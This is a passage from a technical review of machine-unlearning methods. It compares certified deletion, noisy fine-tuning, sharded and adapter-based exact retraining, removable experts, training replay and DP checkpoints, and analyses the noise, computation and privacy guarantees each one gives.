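The computational savings are also modest. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, complete retraining with Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps, so stopping after one or two saves 50% to 90% of the work. Each step needs the Hessian, which has d² entries for a model with d weights, and inverting it takes time proportional to d³. A layer with 3,073 weights has a Hessian of 9.4 million entries, which fits easily in memory. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would need 8 million terabytes. Pandey and colleagues leave faster approximations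 to future work.

### Long sequences of deletions

If a company receives deletion requests for years and compares each new model with one retrained without any of the deleted records, the gap between the two grows with every request, and so does the noise or computation needed to cover it. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, instead compare the real run with an imagined one in which the group now leaving never took part but all earlier deletions happened as they did. Their algorithm, CoSU, responds to each request with a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retained data. These steps bring the two runs closer together, and noise from earlier requests helps to hide the remaining gap. On smooth, strongly convex losses, the noise needed for each request therefore stays below a limit that depends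 on the size of the group and not on the number of earlier requests.

One test of certified deletion used a linear classifier on features from a frozen image network, with 279,306 handwritten digits from 2,480 people. Each of 100 requests deleted all of one person's digits, at ε = 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy before any request | Average accuracy over the requests | Gradient steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|
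| CoSU, few steps | 88.4% | 81.0% | 5 |
| CoSU, more steps | 88.4% | 87.4% | 51 |
| Full retraining | 88.4% | 88.3% (after the last request) | 200 |
| DP, sized for the largest contributor | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0 |
| DP, at most 34 images per person | 79.6% | 79.6% | 0 |

When each request deleted a single image, five steps were enough to reach about 88.5% accuracy, while *Descent-to-Delete* needed about 340 steps per request. Part of this reduction comes from the less demanding reference process, since the separate certificates don't combine into a guarantee that the final model resembles one retrained without all the deleted groups.

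The certificate also assumes that people decide to leave independently of one another and of the published models, and that the company withdraws each old model when it releases a new one. Benarroch and colleagues tested linked requests using an artificial user with 16 copies of one mislabelled image. They measured leakage on the same Gaussian scale as Pandey and colleagues, with a certified limit of 0.30. When one request removed all 16 copies, the attack reached 0.15. When eight separate requests removed them, each with its own certificate, it reached 0.91. For an ordinary user, the attack never exceeded 0.14, even with split requests. A company could avoid the problem for one person by deleting all their records together, but it may not know that several people are leaving for the same reason.

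### Certifying only the last layer

To use these methods with a large model, a developer can freeze the network and train only a linear layer, called a head, on its output. The frozen network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and the head uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether a review is positive. Training the head is a convex problem, however complicated the network is.

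Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of places, using an image network that others had trained on public Instagram pictures. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 required noise and regularisation that lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining the last layer. They also classified film reviews using features from RoBERTa, a language model, and again found that they could allow for many deletions with little loss of accuracy. Certified deletion saves little computation in absolute terms, because retraining the last layer is already fast. It is more useful here when requests arrive constantly or the original data are no longer easy to access.

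### Rounding errors in the released head

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In ridge regression, a service can handle each deletion by subtracting the record's contribution from its stored H and B, and each subtraction may add a small rounding error. Suppose that in the earlier example the stored H has drifted from 6 to 6.01. Even if the service solves its stored equation exactly, it releases a weight of 6/6.01, or about 0.9983, which is 0.17% below the correct value of 1. Checking the weight against the stored equation would not reveal this error, even though it violates a developer's promise to stay within 0.1% of the correct value.

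Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, designed *Executable Release Certification* to catch such errors. The developer fixes a tolerance in advance, and a separate verifier approves a head only after proving that it lies within that tolerance of the exactly retrained one. For ridge regression, the verifier keeps an approximate inverse P of the Hessian and a running upper limit on how far the stored H and B may have drifted. It uses these to calculate an upper bound δ on how far PH is from the identity matrix and an upper bound ρ on the length of P(B − Hw), where w is the head and H and B are the exact values. (This δ is unrelated to the δ of DP.) The head then lies within ρ/(1 − δ) of the exactly retrained one, which the verifier never has to compute. In the example, a drift limit of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0017, which exceeds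 the tolerance, so the verifier withholds the head.

Zhao and colleagues showed the need for this in a stress test of 9,000 heads on frozen DINOv2 image features and RoBERTa text features. They stored H and B in 32-bit numbers and included numerically difficult conditions. Checking only the stored equation approved 1,703 heads that missed a tolerance of 0.1%. The new verifier approved none that missed it, but it also approved only 4,838 of the 7,293 heads that did meet the tolerance at the first check. With 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 heads met the tolerance and the verifier approved every one. For heads of this size, storing the numbers more precisely therefore prevents most of the failures, and the verifier can prove that a head meets the tolerance.

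Zhao and colleagues' largest test used a safety-classification head with 3,073 weights on frozen features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They ran streams of 1,000 deletions and compared verification methods at 21 points along three of them. The verifier approved the head at all 21, taking a median of 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for building the proof from scratch each time. Keeping the proof up to date takes work after every deletion, so it saves time overall only if the developer checks more than about 22 times per 1,000 deletions. A simpler verifier, which tracked the size of the error but not its direction, approved the head at none of the 21 points. The full verifier also proved that about 95% of the head's decisions on a fixed set of inputs matched those of the exactly retrained head.

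The number format of the released head also matters. In one test, Zhao and colleagues proved that no head stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, could meet the tolerance, but a head in another 16-bit format could. Rounding also affects older certificates. When Zhao's team added strict error bounds to Guo and colleagues' digit classifier, the classifier needed retraining up to four requests earlier, after 273 deletions instead of 277 in one run.

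The developer still has to add noise to the head to hide the deleted record, and the verifier's bound determines how much. If the head is within distance C of the retrained one, Gaussian noise with standard deviation C/ε gives the same kind of protection as in Pandey and colleagues' work.

### What the frozen network still holds

In the Llama experiment, the certificate covers about one weight in a million. It doesn't cover the influence of records on the frozen network, because the reference process uses the same network. If a deleted text was also in the pretraining data, the features of every retained record may still depend on it, even if the head is retrained exactly. The certified head only classifies text, and the underlying language model can still reproduce anything it has memorised if someone prompts it to write.

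Guo and colleagues address this by training the network itself with DP, so that the ε values of the network and the head add up. They tested this on photographs of house numbers, with enough protection for ten deletions. At a total ε of about 0.1, a DP-trained network with a certified head reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with DP reached 22.7%. A deletion request changes only the head, so the network has to be private enough from the start. For example, adding a head certified at ε = 1 to VaultGemma would give a combined ε of up to 3 for a sequence used to train both. An ordinary pretrained network has no ε to add, so the certificate covers only the head.

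## Can noisy fine-tuning certify deletion from a deep network?

Certifying only the last layer leaves out most of what a large model has learned. The loss for the rest of the network isn't convex. It can have many low points, and two training runs that differ by a few records may end at different ones, so a Newton step can't reliably predict where retraining would have ended. Noisy fine-tuning avoids this prediction. The developer keeps training the model on the retained data and adds random noise at every step, until nobody can tell whether the process began from the original model or a retrained one. The proof holds for any network and any loss, but the noise it requires grows with the number of weights, and in a large model that noise overwhelms whatever the model had learned.

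### Earlier methods and their assumptions

Earlier certificates for non-convex losses require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. The developer usually also has to know L, because the amount of noise needed depends on it.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise from the start of training. Each step follows the gradient over the whole dataset, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the weights back if they leave a ball of fixed radius. After enough steps, the distribution of the resulting model depends on the data but not on the starting point. When a deletion request arrives, the developer continues the same process on the retained data, and the distribution moves towards the one that retraining would produce. Chien and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence between the two distributions shrinks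 by at least a certain factor with every step.

For a non-convex loss, that factor can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the radius of the ball plus the longest gradient step comes to 1, and each step adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to every weight. By the formula, halving the divergence then takes more than 10^19 steps. Chien and colleagues consider the non-convex bound too loose for practical use and tested only logistic regression. In those tests, one noisy step was enough to delete one record, compared with 10,000 steps for retraining.

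Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, add noise only to the finished model. After a deletion request, the developer loads a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), repeats the last K of the T training steps on the retained data, and adds fresh noise. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K,

where η is the step size and m of the n records leave. The first factor limits how far the original run had drifted from a retraining run by the time of the checkpoint. The second limits how much the remaining steps can magnify that distance. On a strongly convex loss those steps would shrink it instead, which is why *Descent-to-Delete* needs so little noise.

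Rewinding therefore lowers the required noise substantially only when most of training is repeated. For a network that predicts the length of hospital stays, Mu and Klabjan's estimate of L implies that the distance can grow by about 0.2% per step over roughly 3,600 steps. Repeating the second half of training then lowers the required noise by only 6%, and repeating the last 90% lowers it by about half.

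Mu and Klabjan's largest network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with 11.2 million weights. It learned to label photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and they then deleted about 2% of the data. Repeating 19% of the training took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original run. But the certificate depends on L and the largest possible gradient, both of which they estimated by sampling. They also acknowledge that every certified method in their comparison kept reasonable accuracy only at very high ε.

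In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues proposed a third approach, which uses a Newton step for deep networks. As Mu and Klabjan describe it, the method confines the weights to a ball, takes one approximate Newton step and adds Gaussian noise. It needs bounds on the smallest curvature of the loss and on how fast the curvature changes, and its noise grows with the radius of the ball. Mu and Klabjan object that any two models in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so noise of that order would hide the difference between them even without the Newton step. In their hospital experiment, the step took 294 seconds, while training had taken 266.

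### How noisy fine-tuning works

Koloskova and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption and place no conditions on how the developer trained the original model. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Clip the vector of all the model's weights to length C0.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data and clip it to length C1.
3. Move the weights by −γ times the sum of the clipped gradient and λ times the weights, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Here γ is the step size, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy updates.
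4. Fine-tune on the retained data in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise. This can't weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the forget set.

Noisy steps on retained data strengthen the guarantee because the noise hides part of the distance between two runs, one starting from the original model and the other from a model retrained without the forget set. After clipping, the two starting models are at most 2C0 apart. Both runs then use the same retained data, and gradient clipping ensures that one step adds at most 2γC1 to the distance between them.

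The proof divides the distance between the two runs into shares and uses the noise at each step to hide one share. Hiding a distance a with noise σ adds an amount proportional to a²/σ² to the Rényi divergence. Because the distance is squared, hiding many small shares increases the divergence less than hiding the whole distance at once. If σ is 1, hiding a distance of 10 in one step adds 100 units, while hiding a distance of 1 in each of ten steps adds only 10 in total. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues introduced this argument in 2018 for convex losses, where gradient steps don't push the two runs apart. Koloskova's team extended it to any loss by using clipping to limit how far the runs can separate.

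Without weight decay, and for ε below 3 log(1/δ), their Theorem 4.1 guarantees (ε, δ)-unlearning if

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) / (ε²T) · (C0 + C1γT)².

The product C1γT is the farthest the clipped gradients can move the model in T steps. The reference process is the same noisy procedure applied to the retrained model.

With weight decay, and γλ between ½ and 1, the condition becomes

σ² = 72γλ log(1/δ) / ε² · (C0(1 − γλ)^T + C1/λ)².

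The term with C0 now shrinks exponentially, so a few steps can remove almost all of the initial difference. But weight decay shrinks the original weights at the same rate, including everything the developer wanted to keep.

A second variant clips the whole model instead of the gradient at every step. Each step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1, so the number of steps needed grows only with log(1/δ). This variant can need more noise per step when the step size is small.

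### How much noise a large model would need

With no weight decay and a step size of γ = C0/(C1T), the clipped gradients can move the model by at most C0 in total. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, log(1/δ) is about 11.5, and the theorem then gives σ² ≈ 414 C0²/T. The variances of the T noise vectors add, so T cancels and the total noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 20.4 C0. Across d weights, the accumulated noise has a length of about 20.4 √d · C0.

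| What the developer fine-tunes | Weights, d | Length of the accumulated noise | Farthest the gradients can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 4,000 | 1,300 C0 | C0 |
| Small image classifier | 20,000 | 2,900 C0 | C0 |
| LoRA adapter | 1 million | 20,000 C0 | C0 |
| Language model | 1 billion | 640,000 C0 | C0 |

The clipped model also has a length of at most C0, so in the language model the noise is at least 640,000 times as long as the model. A larger C0 doesn't improve this ratio, because the noise grows in proportion. More steps spread the noise out without reducing the total. Even if the gradient steps were too small to teach the model anything, the noise would only fall by half.

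Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation than Theorem 4.1 in practice, but it can't change these figures much. With this step size, the noise has to hide a total distance of up to 4C0. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact formula for Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation of 3.73 times that distance, or 14.9 C0 per weight. Over all the weights, the noise has a norm of about 470,000 C0 for the language model and 15,000 C0 for the adapter.

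An adapter needs less noise in absolute terms, but the noise would still be thousands of times the adapter's length and would overwhelm it. As with a certified head, the certificate also wouldn't cover the underlying model.

In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write that dropping the smoothness assumption makes these methods more applicable to large non-convex models. Dropping it does allow more kinds of network, including those whose smoothness constant L nobody can calculate, but size is a separate obstacle. Koloskova and colleagues warn that their method may be hard to scale to very large numbers of weights.

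### What the experiments showed

Koloskova and colleagues experimented on small models. They certified deletion from whole networks of about 4,000 weights on handwritten digits and 20,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They deleted a random 10% of the training data and aimed for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps and was followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the number of passes over the data that each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Noise added once" means clipping the model, adding all the noise in a single step and then fine-tuning.

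| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning (gradient clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

They also trained a three-layer head of roughly 20,000 weights on a frozen ResNet-18. It reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

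These savings probably do not come from knowledge that survived the noise. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery in the run where accuracy fell almost to zero as a sign that the model had kept useful information. But with γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halved the weights at each of the 30 noisy steps. An original model of length 20 would contribute a vector of length 0.00000002 at the end, while the noise had a length of about 40. The recovery more likely reflects a good random starting point, or that the team chose separate settings for each computing budget.

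The noise levels listed for these runs also look too low for ε = 1. In one run on handwritten digits, C0 was 0.01, the single gradient step could move the model by another 0.01, and σ was 0.0283. Two runs could then be 0.04 apart, and at that distance this much noise gives an ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Other listed runs follow the same pattern. The guarantee is still meaningful, since an attacker could guess which model they have correctly only about 76% of the time. But the method that adds noise once used a σ of 0.097 to hide a distance of only 0.02, so the comparison in the table favours noisy fine-tuning.

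### Why a certificate for every starting point can't beat retraining

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with several million weights. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% as soon as the noisy steps began, and it did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

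They then asked whether better settings could avoid the collapse. For weak weight decay (λC0 < C1), they show that any noise level that the existing proof can certify must satisfy

σ² ≥ γ(2 − γλ) · (2q/ε_R) · (2 − λC0/C1) · C0C1,

however many steps the developer takes. Here q is the order of the Rényi divergence and ε_R is the limit on it. The bound exists because every gradient step can push the two runs further apart, so each step needs some noise just to offset its own effect. A smaller step size lowers the noise per step, but it also increases the number of steps required. Dolgova and Stich stress that this is a limit of the proof technique. Another algorithm or a better analysis might need less noise.

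Their second argument concerns the certificate itself. The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses nothing about the original model except that clipping has placed it within C0 of zero. It therefore covers every pair of starting points in that ball, including a trained model and one with random weights. If a run "fails" when it doesn't reach the desired accuracy, the certificate implies

Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from the trained model] + 2δ.

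Suppose that noisy fine-tuning from the trained model, including the ordinary fine-tuning at the end, reaches 85% accuracy within 1,000 steps in 99% of runs. At ε = 1, the same 1,000 steps from random weights must then reach 85% in about 97% of runs. Training from random weights on the retained data is retraining, so the developer can retrain in 1,000 steps without the original model. Deletion therefore can't be much faster than the fastest way to retrain, as long as the developer fixes the number of steps in advance.

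Dolgova and Stich don't call their result a strict impossibility. If deletion fails in 40% of runs, the bound at ε = 1 exceeds 100% and gives no information about random weights, and a slightly lower success rate might take far fewer steps to reach. The result also doesn't contradict the savings that Koloskova's team measured, because they compared their method with one particular retraining recipe. But it suggests that a developer could get much the same savings by starting the noisy procedure from random weights. This fits with how little of the original model survived in the run with strong weight decay.

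### Adding noise to one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich change the method by dividing the weight space into k orthogonal blocks, then training and adding noise in one block at a time while freezing the others. Each block receives 1/k of the Rényi budget, but the limits on the distance and the gradient within a block also shrink by a factor of about √k, so the required σ stays the same. Over the whole schedule, every weight receives as much noise as before, but each step disturbs only part of the model.

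They also replace the worst-case distance 2C0 with Δ, an upper bound on the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The two models may be close if both runs start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. The argument about random weights then no longer applies, because a random model is normally much further than Δ from the trained one, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

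To measure the effect of the blocks alone, the experiments used the same Δ for standard noisy fine-tuning and the block-wise version. One test deleted all images of the digit 5 from a network with 4.36 million weights. At ε = 75, standard noisy fine-tuning ended with 14.2% test accuracy and the block-wise version with 88.1%, close to the 89.3% from retraining. For ViT-Tiny with two blocks and a random 10% of the data deleted, accuracy still fell to about 22% during the noisy phase at ε = 30, but it recovered to 88.5%. At ε = 50, it fell to 38% and recovered to 89.7%. Using more blocks made little difference to the final accuracy.

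The block-wise schedule does much less damage in these results, but the certificates are very weak. At ε = 30, a property of the model can be 10 trillion times as likely after deletion as under the reference process. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the listed budget is ε = 165,000, which guarantees nothing, so the evidence of forgetting comes from a membership inference attack. After the deletion of a whole class, which gave the most striking comparison with retraining, the attack classified every deleted image as one the model had not trained on, just as it did after retraining. The block-wise method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% test accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%.

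### A measured distance instead of a proved one

The block-wise certificate holds only if the original and retrained models are within Δ of each other. Dolgova and Stich cite theoretical bounds on this distance for convex losses and some shallow networks, but there is no general bound for deep networks, so they estimated Δ from ten pairs of training runs. The two runs in a pair shared their starting weights, random seeds and data order, but one run had a random 10% of the data, or a whole class, replaced with other records.

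Ten pairs are too few to establish the small failure probability that a certificate normally requires. Even if the developer sets Δ to the largest of ten measured distances, they can be 95% confident, without further assumptions, only that fewer than 26% of future pairs will exceed it. Establishing a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the δ in most of these experiments, at the same confidence would take about 300,000 pairs. The estimate also applies only to deletions like those in the calibration runs, and the people who ask for deletion may not be a random 10% of the dataset.

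If Δ later turns out to be too small, the developer can keep the model and recalculate its guarantee. Doubling Δ quadruples the Rényi divergence, which raises an ε of 30 to about 79 under Dolgova and Stich's conversion. The calibration takes a lot of computation, because every pair includes at least one new training run of the kind that unlearning is supposed to avoid. This hardly matters for a small image classifier, and one estimate can serve many similar requests. But ten such runs for a large language model would take far more computation than retraining it once.

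### The largest networks with a certificate

The largest networks in these experiments are two ResNet-18 classifiers with about 11 million weights each, and both needed an ε too large to give a useful guarantee. For a model with a billion weights, about 90 times as many, the noise vector at the same ε would be more than nine times as long relative to C0.

Zhang and colleagues counted 11 papers on certified unlearning for non-convex losses, compared with 98 on approximate methods without a certificate. In their own test on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, they used three of the uncertified methods. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, does have a certificate, but it comes from private training, which lowered the model's accuracy before anyone had asked for a deletion.

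## Can a large model be retrained exactly, only faster?

Retraining without the deleted records removes every trace of them and needs no added noise, so the number of weights causes no special difficulty. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which several methods reduce by changing how the original training works. The developer has to adopt these methods before anyone asks for a deletion, and most of them leave part of the model outside the guarantee.

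### Splitting the data into shards

The standard example of faster exact retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) divide the training data at random into shards and train a separate model independently on each. The models' majority vote is the system's answer. A deletion request affects only the model whose shard held the record, so with 20 shards the developer retrains on a twentieth of the data.

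Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The program trains each model on the first slice of its shard, saves a checkpoint, continues on the first two slices together, and so on. If the deleted record was in slice 30, retraining resumes from the checkpoint after slice 29. With 50 slices, deleting a record requires repeating about 4% of the shard's training if it was in the last slice, all of it if it was in the first, and about 67% on average.

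The result has exactly the distribution that sharded training on the retained data would have given. But most developers would have trained a single model, and the ensemble can be less accurate from the start. The table gives results for 20 shards of 50 slices. The third column follows from placing the deleted records at random.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Shards affected, on average | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost to SISA |
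|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The speed-up shrinks quickly because a few dozen scattered deletion requests reach nearly every shard. Accuracy drops sharply on ImageNet because each model sees too few examples of each class. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop to about 2 points by starting from a pretrained network, but the guarantee doesn't cover that network, which all the shards share.

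Applying SISA to a whole language model would also take a lot of storage and computation. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, split into 20 shards of 50 slices, the developer would have to store 1,000 checkpoints of 14 gigabytes each and run 20 models for every answer.

### Removable adapters and prompts

Later methods keep one frozen pretrained model and isolate each record's influence only within the small parts that fine-tuning adds. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, S3T. It trains the LoRA adapter in the model's top layer on slice 1 and freezes it, then trains the adapter in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model. A record in slice 3 influences only the third adapter and those trained after it. To delete the record, the developer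 switches those adapters off, which needs no training.

If slice 1 always came first, a deletion from it would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has three usable adapters, trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. According to the theoretical analysis, training more copies than there are slices doesn't increase the number of deletions the system can handle before it needs full retraining.

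Before any deletion, this arrangement costs almost no accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the scores after instruction tuning were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama2-13B | 50.5% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.2% | 59.2% | 59.6% |

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested actual deletions only on image classifiers. Across 1,000 requests, S3T spent 2.8 times less time on deletion than SISA and 25 times less than retraining after every request.

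The method is called exact because no active part of the model was trained on the deleted record. This is a weaker guarantee than matching a model fine-tuned on all the retained data. Switching off an adapter also discards what it learned from other records, and the pattern of active adapters reveals which slice of the data the deleted record came from.

*LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to images. It sorts private images into groups of similar ones and trains a separate prompt and classifier head for each group. The prompt is a 30-pixel frame laid over the edge of every image. Deleting an image means retraining its group's frame and head. On CIFAR-100 this took 12 seconds, compared with 4,048 seconds when all images shared one frame. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 69.5% after half the private images were deleted.

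The paper describes the method as suitable for models with billions of parameters, but the network in its ViT-B experiments had only about 85 million. It also reports that full retraining takes days, but that time includes retraining the public network, which no deletion request in this setting would affect. The groups depend on a random sample of private images. If someone deletes an image from that sample, the developer has to sort the images again and may have to retrain many frames.

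### Removable experts

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, isolates data in much larger parts of a language model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several interchangeable networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train all the experts together, which spreads the influence of each text across them. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) finds that the texts to be forgotten activate many experts in DeepSeek and Qwen models, so removing one expert would not remove their influence.

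*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains each expert separately, starting from a public model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward networks and trains the copies on 50 billion tokens of their own data while keeping everything else frozen. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public model, the developer can combine the experts without further training. To withdraw a dataset, the developer removes its expert and the corresponding row of the router.

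In a comparison with three added datasets, the public model averaged 36.9 points over 24 tasks and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data reached 51.5, but took about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. When trained on half the data, with the same computation as FlexOlmo, it reached 46.3. The final FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and experts for seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance fell on news generation and stayed largely the same elsewhere.

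They write that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic version, but an optional last step weakens the guarantee. The developer trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble each private dataset, then tunes the whole router on those documents. The choice of documents depends on the private data, and the router's tuned rows for the other experts stay in place after the removal. For a strict guarantee, the developer has to repeat the tuning without the withdrawn dataset or skip the step. Skipping it lowers the final model's average score slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

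A removable expert works best when a whole dataset must be removed at once, for example when a newspaper's licence expires. To delete one person's details from the news data, the developer would have to retrain the news expert on the remaining text. The method also doesn't protect the data before the expert is removed. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to reproduce the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data, and 0.1% from a model that wasn't trained on them.

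The largest gap in all three methods is the shared base model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests never concern the pretraining data, and the LMEraser team assumes there are no concerns about deleting public data. But public web pages also contain personal data, and these methods leave it in the base model, as a certified head does.

### Replaying the training run

Another approach is to keep a single ordinary model and repeat part of its training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs enough about a run to repeat it bit for bit without the deleted records. For every small batch, the program writes a 32-byte entry containing the random seed, the learning rate, the optimiser step number, the batch length, a marker for the end of a step and two check values. A separate list gives the order of the examples. For a run with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model,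 the log and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

When a request arrives, the developer makes a copy of the training data without the deleted texts and loads the last checkpoint from before training used any of them. The program repeats the run from that checkpoint. Wherever a deleted text appears in the list, the program inserts a dummy text and multiplies its loss by zero, so the batch keeps its shape and the other texts keep their places and random numbers.

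Two details keep the deleted texts from affecting the rest of the training. The program adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing a text from an average would change the divisor and rescale the other texts' gradients. It also skips any optimiser step that contains only deleted texts. The optimiser, AdamW, carries momentum from earlier steps and shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so it would change the model even with a gradient of zero.

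In the test with Pythia 2.8B, the developer deleted a random 5% of the data (1,013 of 20,256 sequences). The replayed model matched a reference run in all 2,775,208,960 weights and in the optimiser's stored state. Llama 3.2 1B also matched exactly after the developer deleted 400 of 4,000 question-answer pairs from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors.

The reference run started from the same checkpoint and used the same zero weights, but still had the deleted texts on disk. The match therefore shows that the replay is deterministic and doesn't need those texts. X notes that the two runs share most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error in that code. All the tests ran on a single graphics processor and covered short continuations of finished models. Nobody has shown that the method works for a pretraining run spread over thousands of processors, and it can't be applied to a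 model whose developer kept no log.

### Why replay rarely saves much

The replay has to start before the earliest deleted record. If k deleted records lie at random positions in a single pass over the data, they divide the run into k + 1 stretches with the same average length. Only the first stretch comes before all the deleted records, so the expected share to replay is about k/(k + 1), even with a checkpoint just before the earliest one.

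| Records deleted, k | Expected share to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The Pythia replay therefore took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Repeated passes over the data increase the share of the run that must be replayed, because every record already appears in the first pass. With five passes, as in the Llama test, deleting a single record would require replaying 90% of the run on average.

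Replay saves more when the deleted records come late in training. In a smaller model, deleting 1% of the data from near the end meant repeating 41% of the steps. A developer who expects requests mainly from certain users could therefore put those users' data last. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest ordering the slices by how likely deletion requests are. This doesn't help with unexpected requests.

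Exact replay also has a privacy drawback if the old model is still in circulation. Independent training runs differ in random ways that can partly hide the effect of one record. Exact replay uses the same seeds and data order, so every difference between the old and new models comes from the deleted records. If a deleted record appeared only in the last step, anyone with both models can see directly how it changed that update.

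### Starting again from a private checkpoint

Another option is to restart from a model trained with DP. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) first trains a base model with DP and stores it. It then fine-tunes a copy on all the data without DP, to recover the accuracy lost to DP, and releases that copy. When a deletion request arrives, it discards the released model and fine-tunes the stored one on the retained data.

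By the post-processing property, the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-close to one that went through both stages without the deleted record. Bourtoule and colleagues wouldn't count this as unlearning, because they require a deleted record to have no influence. That would mean ε = 0, and a model trained at ε = 0 learns nothing from its data.

In their experiments, Al Mahmud and colleagues started from pretrained models and treated fine-tuning on TOFU as all of training. They aimed for ε = 1 and deleted 5% of the data. The utility score combines nine measures of how well the model answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

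| | Phi-1.5B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| How they protected the base model | DP-SGD | Random word replacement |
| Utility after retraining | 0.538 | 0.571 |
| Utility after deletion | 0.512 | 0.532 |
| Time to retrain | 33 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Time per deletion | 17 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Extra time for the original training | 56 minutes | 63 minutes |

At these speeds, four separate deletion requests for Phi, or two for Llama2, save enough time to make up for the extra training. The time per deletion still grows with the amount of retained data, since the fine-tuning passes over all of it.

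The certificates are weaker than ε = 1 suggests. DP-SGD protects each question-answer pair separately, but TOFU has 20 pairs for each author, and deleting 5% of the data removes 200 pairs. Group privacy gives ε = 20 for one author, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 500 million, and ε = 200 for the whole request, which guarantees practically nothing. Al Mahmud and colleagues' proof doesn't adjust for the size of the request.

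DP-SGD took too much computation for Llama2, so the team instead replaced words in the training text, mainly nouns, with randomly chosen similar words. The privacy loss adds up over all the replaced words in a document, and the other words stay unchanged. The bound therefore covers only the replaced words and can't certify the deletion of a whole text.

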